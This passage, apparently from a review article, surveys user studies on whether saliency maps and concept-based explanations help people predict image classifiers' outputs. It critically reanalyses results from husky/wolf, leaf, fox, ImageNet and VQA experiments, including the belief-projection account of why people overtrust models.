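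The comparison between the groups is still fair, since everyone faced the same photos and examples. But the high constant-guess score raises the possibility that maps only made people say "it will report the animal" more often. If a person gives this forecast at random on a share $q$ of the photos, their expected accuracy is

$$q \times \frac{10}{14} + (1-q) \times \frac{4}{14}$$

To gain 5.6 points this way, people with maps would have had to give that forecast about 13 points more often. The figures in the table suggest they gave it slightly less often, on about 64% of the photos compared with 67% for people without maps. So the maps probably helped people tell the photos apart.

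The maps didn't help much, though. People with maps scored slightly above the 56% or so they would have got by guessing randomly with those same shares, and people without maps scored slightly below their equivalent of about 57%. The study gives some evidence that maps improve forecasts, but not that people who study them can anticipate what the classifier will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues similarly write that the classifier remained largely unpredictable even with maps.

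### Noticing features without being able to use them

The maps had a much larger effect on which features people thought the classifier used. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted the features that participants named into those a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur, a saddle or the animal's outline, and general attributes, such as background, lighting and image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. For horses, people with maps named legs, tails and bellies much more often, and color and background less often.

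People could notice the right features and still forecast badly. Legs, for example, look different in photos depending on the angle and pose, and people who concentrate on them may overlook poor lighting that matters more.

When the researchers looked through the examples, they also noticed that maps of missed animals were almost useless, because they usually highlighted very little. Such a map can't show which feature the classifier needed but didn't find. Yet the maps seem to have helped people most with missed animals at test. People may have learned from the successful examples what the classifier needed, then noticed when a test photo lacked it, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

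### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with the same basic design. They used three tasks, in which what people had to learn about the model was quite different:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned a spurious cue. It decided by the background, such as snow or grass, and not by the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape. It seems to have used the veins or the edge of the leaf.
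- **Foxes.** A standard ImageNet classifier often confused the kit fox with the red fox, and people had to learn when it would do so.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's output, then predicted its output for seven new images. The five study images stayed available during the test so people didn't need to memorize them. One group saw no maps, six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method, and a control group saw maps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

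Participants had to pass a practice round and a quiz about the instructions. Each test also contained an extra image that they had just studied, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. Of 1,150 participants, 723 remained: 242 for the huskies, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes, with about 30 people in each group.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was right on half of the images, so people who just named the animal they saw would score 50%. The researchers didn't try to balance the leaf images this way because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

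To compare methods, Colin and colleagues calculate a "utility score":

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$. The numerator is the accuracy of people who studied $K$ examples with explanations ($\psi^{(K)}$), and the denominator is the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without them ($\psi^{(0)}$). The overall utility score combines the three sessions and is in effect the average accuracy with explanations divided by the average accuracy without them. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy.

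For example, people who studied Grad-CAM maps in the husky task scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions. Their average of 82.5% was 1.34 times the 61.6% average of people without maps.

The score is easy to misread when comparing tasks, because the highest possible score depends on how accurately people predict without maps. A perfect forecaster would score 1.62 in the husky task but 1.33 in the leaves task, where people without maps averaged 75.2%. The table below also gives average accuracy for this reason.

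Two of the six methods, Grad-CAM and patch-covering, appeared earlier. The other four use the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The simplest method displays this gradient directly. SmoothGrad averages it over 80 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over seeing no map.

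| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (61.6%) | 1.00 (75.2%) | 1.00 (59.9%) |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |
| Patch-covering | 1.22* (74.9%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.92 (55.4%) |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* (74.0%) | 1.13* (85.0%) | 0.93 (55.6%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 (71.1%) | 1.11* (83.4%) | 0.98 (58.7%) |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 (65.6%) | 1.13* (84.8%) | 1.00 (60.0%) |
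| Gradient × Input | 1.06 (65.7%) | 1.05 (79.6%) | 0.95 (56.7%) |
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 (58.6%) | 1.02 (76.7%) | 0.94 (56.1%) |

The husky experiment shows the clearest benefit of saliency maps in any of the forecasting experiments so far. After five examples with Grad-CAM maps, people forecast the classifier's output more accurately than people without maps did after 15. The task suits saliency maps unusually well because the classifier follows one simple rule, and once a map draws attention to the background, people can easily see whether it contains snow.

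In the leaves task, people without maps improved from 70.1% in the first session to 78.6% in the third. People who saw plain gradient maps began at 83.2% and finished at 82.4%, so their lead shrank from 13 points to 4. The lead of people who saw SmoothGrad maps shrank from 13 points to 8. The maps may mostly have helped people learn faster, and with more examples the groups might have ended up with equal scores.

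The best method also changed from task to task. Plain gradient maps were among the worst for huskies and among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A plain gradient map breaks a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks that are hard to interpret. A Grad-CAM map shows the whole area clearly but is too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf. SmoothGrad was the only method that gave a significant benefit on both tasks.

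No method helped participants predict the classifier's output on the fox images. Five of the six groups with saliency maps scored lower than the group without maps, although the differences between groups were not significant.

### Highlighting alone did not help

The control group's maps came from a model of what draws people's attention in an image. This group did about as well as people without maps, with utility scores of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94. The benefit of real maps for huskies and leaves must therefore come from the information they contain about the classifier. This control makes the evidence stronger than that of Alqaraawi and colleagues, who only compared people who saw maps with people who didn't.

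Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their data don't support this very well. With 30 people per group and 21 forecasts each, the standard error of the difference between two groups at around 60% accuracy is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{30 \times 21}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The control group was 3.0 points behind in the husky task and 3.8 points behind in the fox task, but 1.6 points ahead in the leaves task. Differences of this size could easily be chance.

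### Did the foxes look too similar?

When the researchers looked into why maps failed with the foxes, they found that the maps were no less faithful there and no more visually complex. Their preferred explanation is that a map shows where the important features are but not what about them matters. Someone who learns that the classifier relies on a fox's ears still doesn't know whether it uses their width or how pointed they are. This matters little when the highlighted regions of the two classes look obviously different, as snow and grass do, but when the regions look alike, knowing where to look may be useless.

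To test this, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method marked as most important in images of the two classes, then measured how similar the patches from one class looked to those from the other. They used LPIPS, which compares images by the patterns they produce inside a neural network and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. They subtracted the LPIPS score from 1 so that higher values mean more similar patches.

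| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Patch-covering | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

Methods with more similar patches tended to be less useful. The correlation between similarity and the utility score is about −0.75 across the 18 combinations of method and task, and about −0.97 within the husky task alone. In that task, Grad-CAM had the least similar patches and helped the most, while the two methods with the most similar patches helped the least.

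Colin and colleagues propose that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity. But Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on leaves, slightly above every value for the foxes, and people who saw its maps still did significantly better than people without maps. If there is a threshold, it can't be the same for all tasks.

It's also unclear what causes what. A method that scatters its highlights over the whole picture will pick up patches of everything from both classes, and these will tend to look alike, so the high similarity could be a symptom of a messy map. Nobody tested this directly by varying similarity while keeping the rest of the task the same. The three tasks also differed in other ways, such as how regular the classifier's behavior was.

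That last difference could explain the fox result on its own. People without maps scored 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% in the three sessions, so they didn't improve as they saw more examples. The classifier's confusions may not have followed a rule simple enough to learn from 15 images, with or without a map. More examples might help. *VisionLogic* (2025), which adapts this procedure to test other explanations, increases the training to 5, 10 and 15 images in the three sessions.

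Müller accepts feature similarity as one factor in whether saliency maps help. Müller thinks maps help people understand mistakes caused by a spurious cue but not those caused by two classes looking alike. The experiments by Colin and colleagues fit this view well, though the effect of similarity is hard to separate from the broader question of how well maps suit the task.

### Adding "what" to "where"

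If maps failed on the fox task because they don't show what the classifier detects, explanations that do show it should work better. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the same three tasks. Its method explains a classifier through "concepts", visual patterns that recur in the images the classifier assigns to a class.

1. Collect images that the classifier assigns to a class, whether or not it is right, and cut them into crops.
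2. Run the crops through part of the network. This gives a matrix $A$ with one row of activations (the outputs of the network's neurons) per crop.
3. Split $A$ into two smaller matrices without negative numbers, so that $A \approx UW^\top$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop contains each concept.
4. Vary the strength of the concepts at random and measure how much of the change in the classifier's output is due to each. This ranks the concepts by importance.
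5. For each important concept, show the crops that contain it most strongly. For a particular image, also draw a map of where the concept appears.

If a concept mixes several things together, the method can split it further by repeating the process at an earlier layer of the network.

In one demonstration, a classifier had labeled a photo of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map highlighted part of the picture without making the reason clear. CRAFT identified two concepts behind the mistake. One was dirt, which is common in photos of shovels. The other was ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow and which the classifier had apparently detected in the astronaut's suit. The researchers chose these names themselves. CRAFT only produces groups of image crops, and people have to work out what each group has in common.

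Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, CRAFT without the step 5 maps, and ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. Each group had 22 to 32 people. The table repeats the best result for an ordinary saliency map on each task.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best saliency map | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.13 (85.0%) | 1.00 (60.0%) |
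| ACE | 1.15 (71.0%) | 1.05 (78.6%) | 0.78 (47.0%) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 (84.8%) | 1.12 (84.6%) | 0.88 (52.8%) |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 (94.5%) | 1.15 (86.1%) | 0.87 (52.2%) |

In the husky task, people who saw both concepts and maps forecast the classifier's output with 97.3% accuracy in the second session. People who saw only concepts did about as well as those who saw only the best saliency map, and those who saw both did about 10 percentage points better than either group. Here it clearly helped to know both which parts of the image influenced the classifier and what it had detected there.

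On the leaves task, CRAFT scored only about one point higher than SmoothGrad, too little to count as a difference. Fel and colleagues describe CRAFT as a significant improvement on both tasks, but they don't report a test comparing it with the best saliency map.

In the fox task, seeing concepts seems to have made people's predictions worse. People who saw ACE's concepts scored 47.0%, about 13 points below people who saw no explanation and slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Both CRAFT groups scored more than 7 points below the no-explanation group. Fel and colleagues say only that this task needs more work.

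This result is a problem for Colin and colleagues' account. They predicted that people would need to know "what" as well as "where", but the explanation that added "what" did no better. One possibility is that CRAFT doesn't really supply the "what" for foxes, because crops of fox ears don't show people which property of the ears the classifier responds to. Someone could test this with explanations that state the property in words. The other possibility is that the classifier's behavior on these foxes is too irregular for any short explanation to capture.

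Fel and colleagues apparently reused the baseline from Colin and colleagues, since the figures for people without explanations are identical and Fel and colleagues list new participants only for the concept groups. This weakens the comparison with the earlier results, because participants weren't randomly assigned to see concepts or no explanation, and the new participants had to meet slightly different requirements on the crowdwork platform. The 33-point lead over the baseline in the husky task is far too large to be explained by such differences between the groups, but they might explain some of the deficit in the fox task.

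People did better with CRAFT than with ordinary saliency maps on the husky task, but on the fox task they did slightly worse with CRAFT than with any of the six kinds of map. The fox result is an exception to the conclusion in Müller's review that methods combining "where" with "what", such as CRAFT, beat ordinary saliency maps in every study that compared them.

Other evidence on concepts is less favorable. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated artificial images and controlled which attributes mattered to the model, so they knew the right answer when they asked 240 people to identify those attributes. People who simply compared images with the model's outputs did better than people who saw concept-based explanations. This task differs from forecasting but tests the same kind of understanding.

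In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants used concept-based explanations to judge what a model had learned, and they didn't seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the model had included the background of a scene. People in the husky task had a practical reason to pay attention to the background, because it let them forecast the output. Without such a reason, people may overlook it.

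### Language models in place of people

Because experiments like these are slow and expensive, some researchers now replace the participants with language models. *ConSim* (2025) introduced this approach for concept-based explanations of text classifiers. A language model reads examples with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then forecasts the outputs for new texts. As in the human studies, the score is the share of correct forecasts.

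*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with more kinds of explanation, including attributions that mark important words, the closest equivalent of a saliency map for text. Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four language models tested and didn't help with the fourth.

The language models could do well without learning anything about the classifier. On several datasets, they agreed with it more than 70% of the time after seeing only a task description and the class names. The researchers had balanced the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them. A forecaster who always gave the true label would have scored 50%, so a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Language models and text classifiers evidently make some of the same mistakes.

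One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn from the examples. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then help simply by revealing what a label stands for. They wrote a deliberately empty explanation that only named the class, giving "surgeon" as the concept for "Class 0", and it outperformed every real concept-based method they compared it with.

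Participants may also make some of the same mistakes as a classifier, even when experimenters balance right and wrong outputs. If a fox looks ambiguous to both, a person may correctly forecast the classifier's mistake without understanding the classifier. This could be why people without maps scored 60% on the foxes from the first session to the last. It is also a reason to judge a map by how much it raises scores above those of people without maps, rather than by how far people score above 50%.

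## Experiments on guessing a model's answer from a map of the same image

Other researchers show people a saliency map of the test image itself and ask them to guess the model's answer. Ordinary saliency maps haven't reliably helped people do this, though it sounds easier than forecasting from study examples alone. In two experiments, people who saw maps scored 8 and 10 percentage points lower than people who didn't.

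One likely reason is that the maps for two closely competing labels often cover the same region, so a map can't show which label the model chose.

### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang had crowd workers pick out the wrong label that an ImageNet classifier had given a photo. The other four options were random ImageNet labels, so blind guessing would score 20%. Workers in the map condition saw five maps at once, each with a plain-language description. Three of the maps came from the perturbation method, one from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad.

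The researchers ran two experiments with 150 workers in total. In the first, they showed 100 photos with maps and 100 different photos without, and nine workers judged each photo. Accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without (p < 0.05). Part of that gap arose because the set without maps contained more of the mistakes that are easy to guess. With the same mix as the set with maps, accuracy without maps would have been about 79%, and the gap would have been 6 points instead of 8.

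The second experiment fixed this by using the same 200 new photos in both conditions, with separate workers (42 with maps and 63 without). The workers' accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without (p < 0.01). Shen and Huang don't report assigning workers to conditions at random, so one group may already have been better at the task. But 36 of the 45 workers in the first experiment took part in both conditions, and the maps seemed to lower accuracy there too.

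### Which mistakes became harder to guess

Shen and Huang also sorted the mistakes by probable cause. They judged the cause by looking at the photos, not by measuring what the classifier did. An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.

| Probable cause of the mistake | First experiment, no maps | First experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
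| Classifier used only part of the object | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| Classifier chose another object in the photo | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| Wrong label looks similar to the true one | 87% | 71%* | 84% | 66%* |
| Background goes with the wrong label | 75% | 54%* | 59% | 41%* |
| ImageNet's own label is wrong | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| All mistakes | 81% | 73%* | 73% | 63%* |

Almost all of the drop in accuracy in the second experiment came from photos with mistakes between similar-looking classes. These were 112 of the 200 photos, and accuracy on them fell by 18 points, which lowered the overall score by 112/200 × 18 ≈ 10 points. Gains and losses on the other photos nearly cancelled out.

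These mistakes were easy to guess without a map because the other options were chosen at random. If the classifier confuses one kind of shark with another, and the other options are things like a toaster and a trombone, people only have to pick the shark, and a map that highlights the shark doesn't help them do that.

That explains why the maps didn't help, but not why they made people's guesses less accurate. Perhaps people abandoned a good strategy and instead searched for a label that matched the highlighted fragments. Five maps at once may also have been too much to take in, and Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps could have interfered with each other. They also suggest that the maps may not capture enough of what the classifier does, that people may not notice small but important differences in them, or that the methods may work badly on the images the classifier gets wrong. The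 experiments don't show which of these explanations are correct.

The result for backgrounds is harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. In one of these photos, the classifier answered "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had no curtain, apparently relying on a spurious cue. Maps helped most when the classifier relied on such a cue in the husky experiment, but they did harm here. However, the husky participants saw the same rule repeated across examples and had only two labels to choose from, while these workers had to interpret each photo from scratch. Someone who sees a bathroom can also guess "shower curtain" without being shown that the background mattered. The size of the effect is uncertain because the second experiment included only 18 such photos.

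Maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had named another object in the photo, as one would expect if a bright patch on that object reveals the answer. The gains weren't significant in either experiment, and the 17 mislabeled photos across both are too few to support any conclusion.

### When people don't know that the model is wrong

Shen and Huang told workers that every answer was a mistake, whereas Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi (2022), in *Perception Visualization*, left participants to judge whether each answer was right. The 98 participants were recruited from graduate students in subjects related to machine learning. They saw 30 photos, each with an explanation, of which the classifier had got 16 right and 14 wrong. The options for guessing the classifier's answer included the answer itself, objects that were really in the photo, and "I just can't tell".

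One group saw Grad-CAM maps. The other saw "perception visualizations", made by training a second network to reconstruct the photo from the classifier's internal features. The reconstruction appears only where the Grad-CAM map is bright, so people see roughly what the classifier detected there. For example, when a classifier mistook a neon sign for a television, the reconstruction looked something like a screen.

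| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | All 30 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 95.9% | 8.3% | ≈55.0% |
| Perception visualization | 75.5% | 35.0% | ≈56.6% |

When the model was wrong, the Grad-CAM group scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing. They had evidently named what they saw in the photo, which matches the model's answer only when the model is right. Someone who did this on every item would score about 53% overall, nearly the same as the Grad-CAM group's score.

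The two groups' overall scores, calculated here from the separate figures, are almost identical. Perception visualizations helped people guess the model's answer when it was wrong, but the reconstructions were blurry and people did worse on photos the model had labeled correctly. If people's accuracy on each kind of photo stayed the same, the Grad-CAM group would score higher overall on any test set where the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Fifty-eight people finished the Grad-CAM survey and 40 finished the other, where more people seem to have dropped out. Giulivi and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their study can't show whether Grad-CAM made people better or worse at the task.

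### Four unnamed classes

*HIVE* leaves out the class names so that people can't answer by naming what they see. Participants see a photo and an explanation for each of four unnamed candidate classes. They choose the class they think is correct and, for some methods, the class they think the model predicted. Each study had 50 participants.

The researchers tested Grad-CAM and BagNet, which produce saliency maps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored patches from training photos. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image and predicts the class with the highest total, so its maps show that evidence directly. The photos came from ImageNet or from CUB, a collection of photos of 200 bird species that most people can't tell apart. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

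| Photos and method | Finding the correct class, model right | Finding the correct class, model wrong | Finding the model's choice, model right | Finding the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
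| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Grad-CAM maps of birds contained a fair amount of information about the model's choice. Even when the model was wrong, people identified its choice more than half the time, but they identified the correct species only about as often as by guessing.

The BagNet scores are more surprising because people only had to pick the map with the most red to find the model's choice, yet they did so about half the time at best. The researchers conclude that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

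In a second version of the ImageNet test, participants also saw the photo's true label. This lowered most scores by a few points. The researchers suggest that knowing the label leads people to favor the map that best fits the object, which may not be the map for the model's choice.

The scores show that people can extract some information from the maps, but 69.2% against a baseline of 25% can't show that Grad-CAM has a large benefit. The four options had no names, so only the maps distinguished them. The researchers didn't include a group without maps because it could only have guessed. In practice, people see the names of the candidates and can compare them with the photo, and a map is useful only if it improves on that. Müller makes the same objection and calls the baseline very weak.

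### Belief in wrong predictions

HIVE's agreement task, which shows people one prediction with its explanation, helps explain why forecasts go wrong. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With BagNet maps of ImageNet photos, the figures were 66.0% and 64.4%. Across all methods and photos, people believed between 53.6% and 67.2% of wrong predictions.

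Someone who believes a wrong prediction will wrongly forecast that the model is right. If they have to forecast the output without seeing it, the same optimism about the model leads them to name the true label, as the Grad-CAM group did in Giulivi and colleagues' survey.

The researchers take this as evidence that explanations cause people to trust even wrong predictions. But the task had no condition without explanations, so people may have been just as trusting without them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers, who saw no maps, expected a VQA model to be right on 75% of items. It is safer to conclude that the explanations did little to help people notice mistakes.

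It's also unclear what made a map convincing. In the 2021 VQA experiment with error maps, people expected success more often when the map covered the relevant region. But HIVE found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map fitted the object.

### Why maps for rival labels look alike

Giulivi and colleagues give an example in which a classifier labeled a photo "cat" when it could also have answered "laundry basket". The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are essentially the same, so neither helps explain why the model chose "cat".

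Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, attribute this problem to Grad-CAM highlighting everything that raises a label's score, including features that raise another label's score just as much. Their example is a photo of a Blue Grosbeak, which differs from the Grandala, another blue bird, mainly in wing color. The maps for the two species are nearly identical and concentrate on the blue body.

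In a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into the final scoring layer, Grad-CAM's weights for a label are proportional to the scoring layer's weights for that label, so two labels with similar weights have similar maps. But the model's choice between labels $c$ and $d$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $y^c - y^d$, which can come from a feature that barely shows in either map.

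Suppose a classifier labels a photo either "kettle" or "teapot" using just two patterns. It detects a rounded body in the middle of the photo with a strength of 10 and a curved spout at the edge with a strength of 2. Multiplying each pattern's strength by a label's weight for that pattern gives the brightness of the label's map at that spot, and adding the two products gives the label's score.

| | Weight for "kettle" | Weight for "teapot" | Map for "kettle" | Map for "teapot" |
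|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, strength 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Spout, strength 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Score | | | 10.6 | 11.0 |

The classifier answers "teapot" rather than "kettle" only because of the spout. Yet the maps for both labels show a bright body and an almost dark spout. A person who sees the map for the classifier's answer cannot tell whether that answer is "kettle" or "teapot". Seeing both maps side by side, as in HIVE, hardly helps.

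Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often maps for different labels highlight the same parts of an image. For each image, they drew maps for the model's top two labels and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of those pixels, but the researchers required only that the typical overlap be below 50%. Most of the five widely used methods they tested, all relatives of Grad-CAM, still failed to distinguish between the labels, even when the labels meant quite different things.

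These photos each had a single label, and the top two labels may well refer to the same object. When rival labels refer to different objects, such as a dog and a cat side by side, the maps can distinguish them. This matches Shen and Huang's table, where maps seemed to help a little when the classifier had chosen another object and did the most harm overall when it had confused two similar classes. Colin and colleagues proposed a different limit for their foxes, which is that the important features of two classes look alike in different photos.

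Overlap can't be the whole explanation. With Grad-CAM, people picked out the model's choice more often among bird species than among ImageNet classes (69.2% against 48.0% when the model was right), even though bird species share more features than most ImageNet classes. The two tests used different classifiers and photos, which may explain the difference, but the maps for similar classes evidently aren't always indistinguishable. Müller suggests that saliency maps failed in HIVE and in the fox experiments because they looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. HIVE's results support this better for BagNet than for Grad-CAM.

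One remedy is to explain the difference between two labels. Zhang and colleagues replace Grad-CAM's weight for each pattern $k$ with

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly to subtract the rival. In the invented case with $\gamma = 1$, the body cancels out and the map for "teapot" shows only the spout, with a brightness of 0.4. Williamson and colleagues use a related method that removes whatever the label's gradient shares with those of the labels the model most often confuses it with.

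Such a map comes closer to showing why the model chose one label over the other, but it may still not be enough to predict the model's answer. If the spout had favored "kettle", the map explaining "kettle" would have highlighted the same spout, so a person would need to know what kind of spout the classifier associates with each label. Both papers evaluate their maps by hiding the brightest pixels and measuring how the model's confidence changes. This tests whether those pixels affect the model's confidence, not whether people can use the maps.

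### Guessing the question

A similar problem arises when the answer depends on how objects relate to each other. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning*, had ten people guess what question a VQA model was answering about images of six colored shapes. The question was which shape was closest to a certain object, which was furthest from it, or how many shared its shape. Participants saw results from either Grad-CAM, which ranks single objects, or the researchers' own method, Taylor-CAM. Taylor-CAM highlights pairs in which changing one object would alter how much the other matters to the answer.

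| Question | Grad-CAM | Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Which shape is closest? | 44% | 76% |
| Which shape is furthest? | 14% | 55% |
| How many have the same shape? | 30% | 48.3% |

With three possible questions, blind guessing would score about 33%, so Grad-CAM was of little use. It was misleading on questions about the furthest shape, because two shapes that are both far from the object in question can be close to each other, and highlighting them makes the question seem to be about closeness. The study is small, and participants guessed the question instead of the answer, but it shows that a map can highlight relevant objects and still leave out the relation that matters.

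### Guessing the image

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses a game in which a VQA model is given a secret image and the player has to pick it out from several similar ones by asking the model questions. If the model answers "5" when asked how many people there are, the player must decide whether to trust that count. Müller counts this as forecasting the model's output, but players see the answer and have to work out which image it came from.

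In the controlled version, 69 crowd workers played 1,469 games with five candidate images each. They alternated between five games without explanations and five with them. Explanations appeared for all five images, so players could check which image's explanation fitted the answer. Some players saw attention maps, some saw the model's answers to five related questions, and some saw both.

| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
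|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.92% | 66.67% |
| Related questions and answers | 64.54% | 71.48% |
| Both | 63.25% | 69.03% |
| All three groups | 64.30% | 69.29% |

Ray and colleagues report an overall gain of 8.14 points over a baseline of 61.15%. That baseline covers only the first block of games and includes players who never saw explanations, a group that happened to do worse than the others. Comparing the same players with and without explanations, as in the table, gives a gain of about 5 points overall and less than 2 for attention maps. The effect of attention maps alone wasn't significant even against the lower 61.15% baseline (p = 0.1).

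An earlier version of the game let about 60 players decide whether to spend extra points on explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. Players used explanations in 61% of games in the first half of the experiment and 91% in the second, so they had more practice, on average, in the games with explanations, which weakens the comparison.

Before learning whether they had won, players in the controlled version also rated how helpful the explanations were. When they gave the top rating, they won significantly more often than in the baseline games without explanations. When they gave lower ratings, they did about the same as in the baseline games or somewhat worse. Attention maps alone helped only slightly, even when players gave them the top rating.

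Ray and colleagues argue that the ratings can't reflect the outcome, because players gave them before they knew it. But a player who is getting close to the right image can probably tell, and may credit the explanation. The researchers did check that the top-rated games weren't just those with easier sets of images.

Ratings from people who weren't playing avoid this problem. Three other workers judged whether each explanation of the secret image was correct, given the question and the model's answer. Players did much worse when these workers judged the explanation wrong, but for attention maps, an explanation they judged correct didn't raise players' chances above the baseline. Ray and colleagues think a bad explanation can make players reject a good answer.

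Correct explanations seemed to help when most of the model's answers were wrong. In those games, players who saw at least one correct explanation won more often than players who saw no explanations (p = 0.013). The researchers believe explanations prompted players to doubt the answers and ask more questions. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correctness of explanations and answers was correlated (0.33 for attention maps). The model probably also interpreted the secret image better in the games with a correct explanation.

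## Cognitive models of how people read a map when the AI is right or wrong

In several of the experiments so far, people expected the model to be right far too often, and explanations helped mainly when it was wrong. Researchers at Rutgers University have proposed that this happens because people assume the model will answer as they would, which the researchers call belief projection. In their account, a saliency map helps when it shows that the model relied on something the person wouldn't have used.

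In three experiments by this group, people who saw maps got better at predicting the model's mistakes and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers. This fits the proposal, but part of the improvement came only from people doubting the model more. The proposal also helps explain why maps failed in other studies, where the model's mistakes didn't come with odd-looking maps.

### Forecasting one's own answer

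Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, showed crowd workers 150 photos with two possible labels for each, such as "barn" and "flagpole". The workers guessed which label a "robot" would choose. The robot was an ImageNet classifier that had labelled 50 of the photos correctly and 100 incorrectly. One option was always the true label. The other was the classifier's answer if that was wrong, and otherwise a label it often confused with the true one. Workers knew the robot sometimes made mistakes, but they received no feedback.

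The analysis covered 631 people in 15 conditions. Some saw saliency maps, some saw two example photos for each label, and some saw both. In some conditions, the labels were only "Category A" and "Category B".

The researchers made the maps with a perturbation method. They applied 1,000 random masks to each photo and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier more confident in its answer. The maps may not have been perfectly faithful, because the researchers made them using the standard version of the classifier, while people predicted the answers of a version with a different final layer.

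Someone who recognizes every photo and always expects the classifier to agree would correctly predict all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. People who saw no explanations came fairly close to that pattern.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect belief projection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Maps and helpful examples (66 people) | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

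Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 5 points, but someone who recognized every photo and always predicted the false label would have scored 67%. People evidently didn't realize that the classifier was wrong on most of these photos. They spent only about six seconds on each photo.

Familiarity made the pattern stronger. Seven other people rated familiarity by how well they could tell each pair of labels apart. When a pair was familiar, participants predicted the classifier's correct answers more accurately and its mistakes less accurately. They seemed to assume that photos they found easy would also be easy for the classifier.

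These results don't separate belief projection from the simpler explanation that people think AI is very accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own. Someone with that belief would also choose the label they thought was true, and do so more successfully with familiar labels. A better test would ask people whether a model will be right about photos they can't label themselves. If they project their own beliefs, they should expect the model to do poorly on those photos too.

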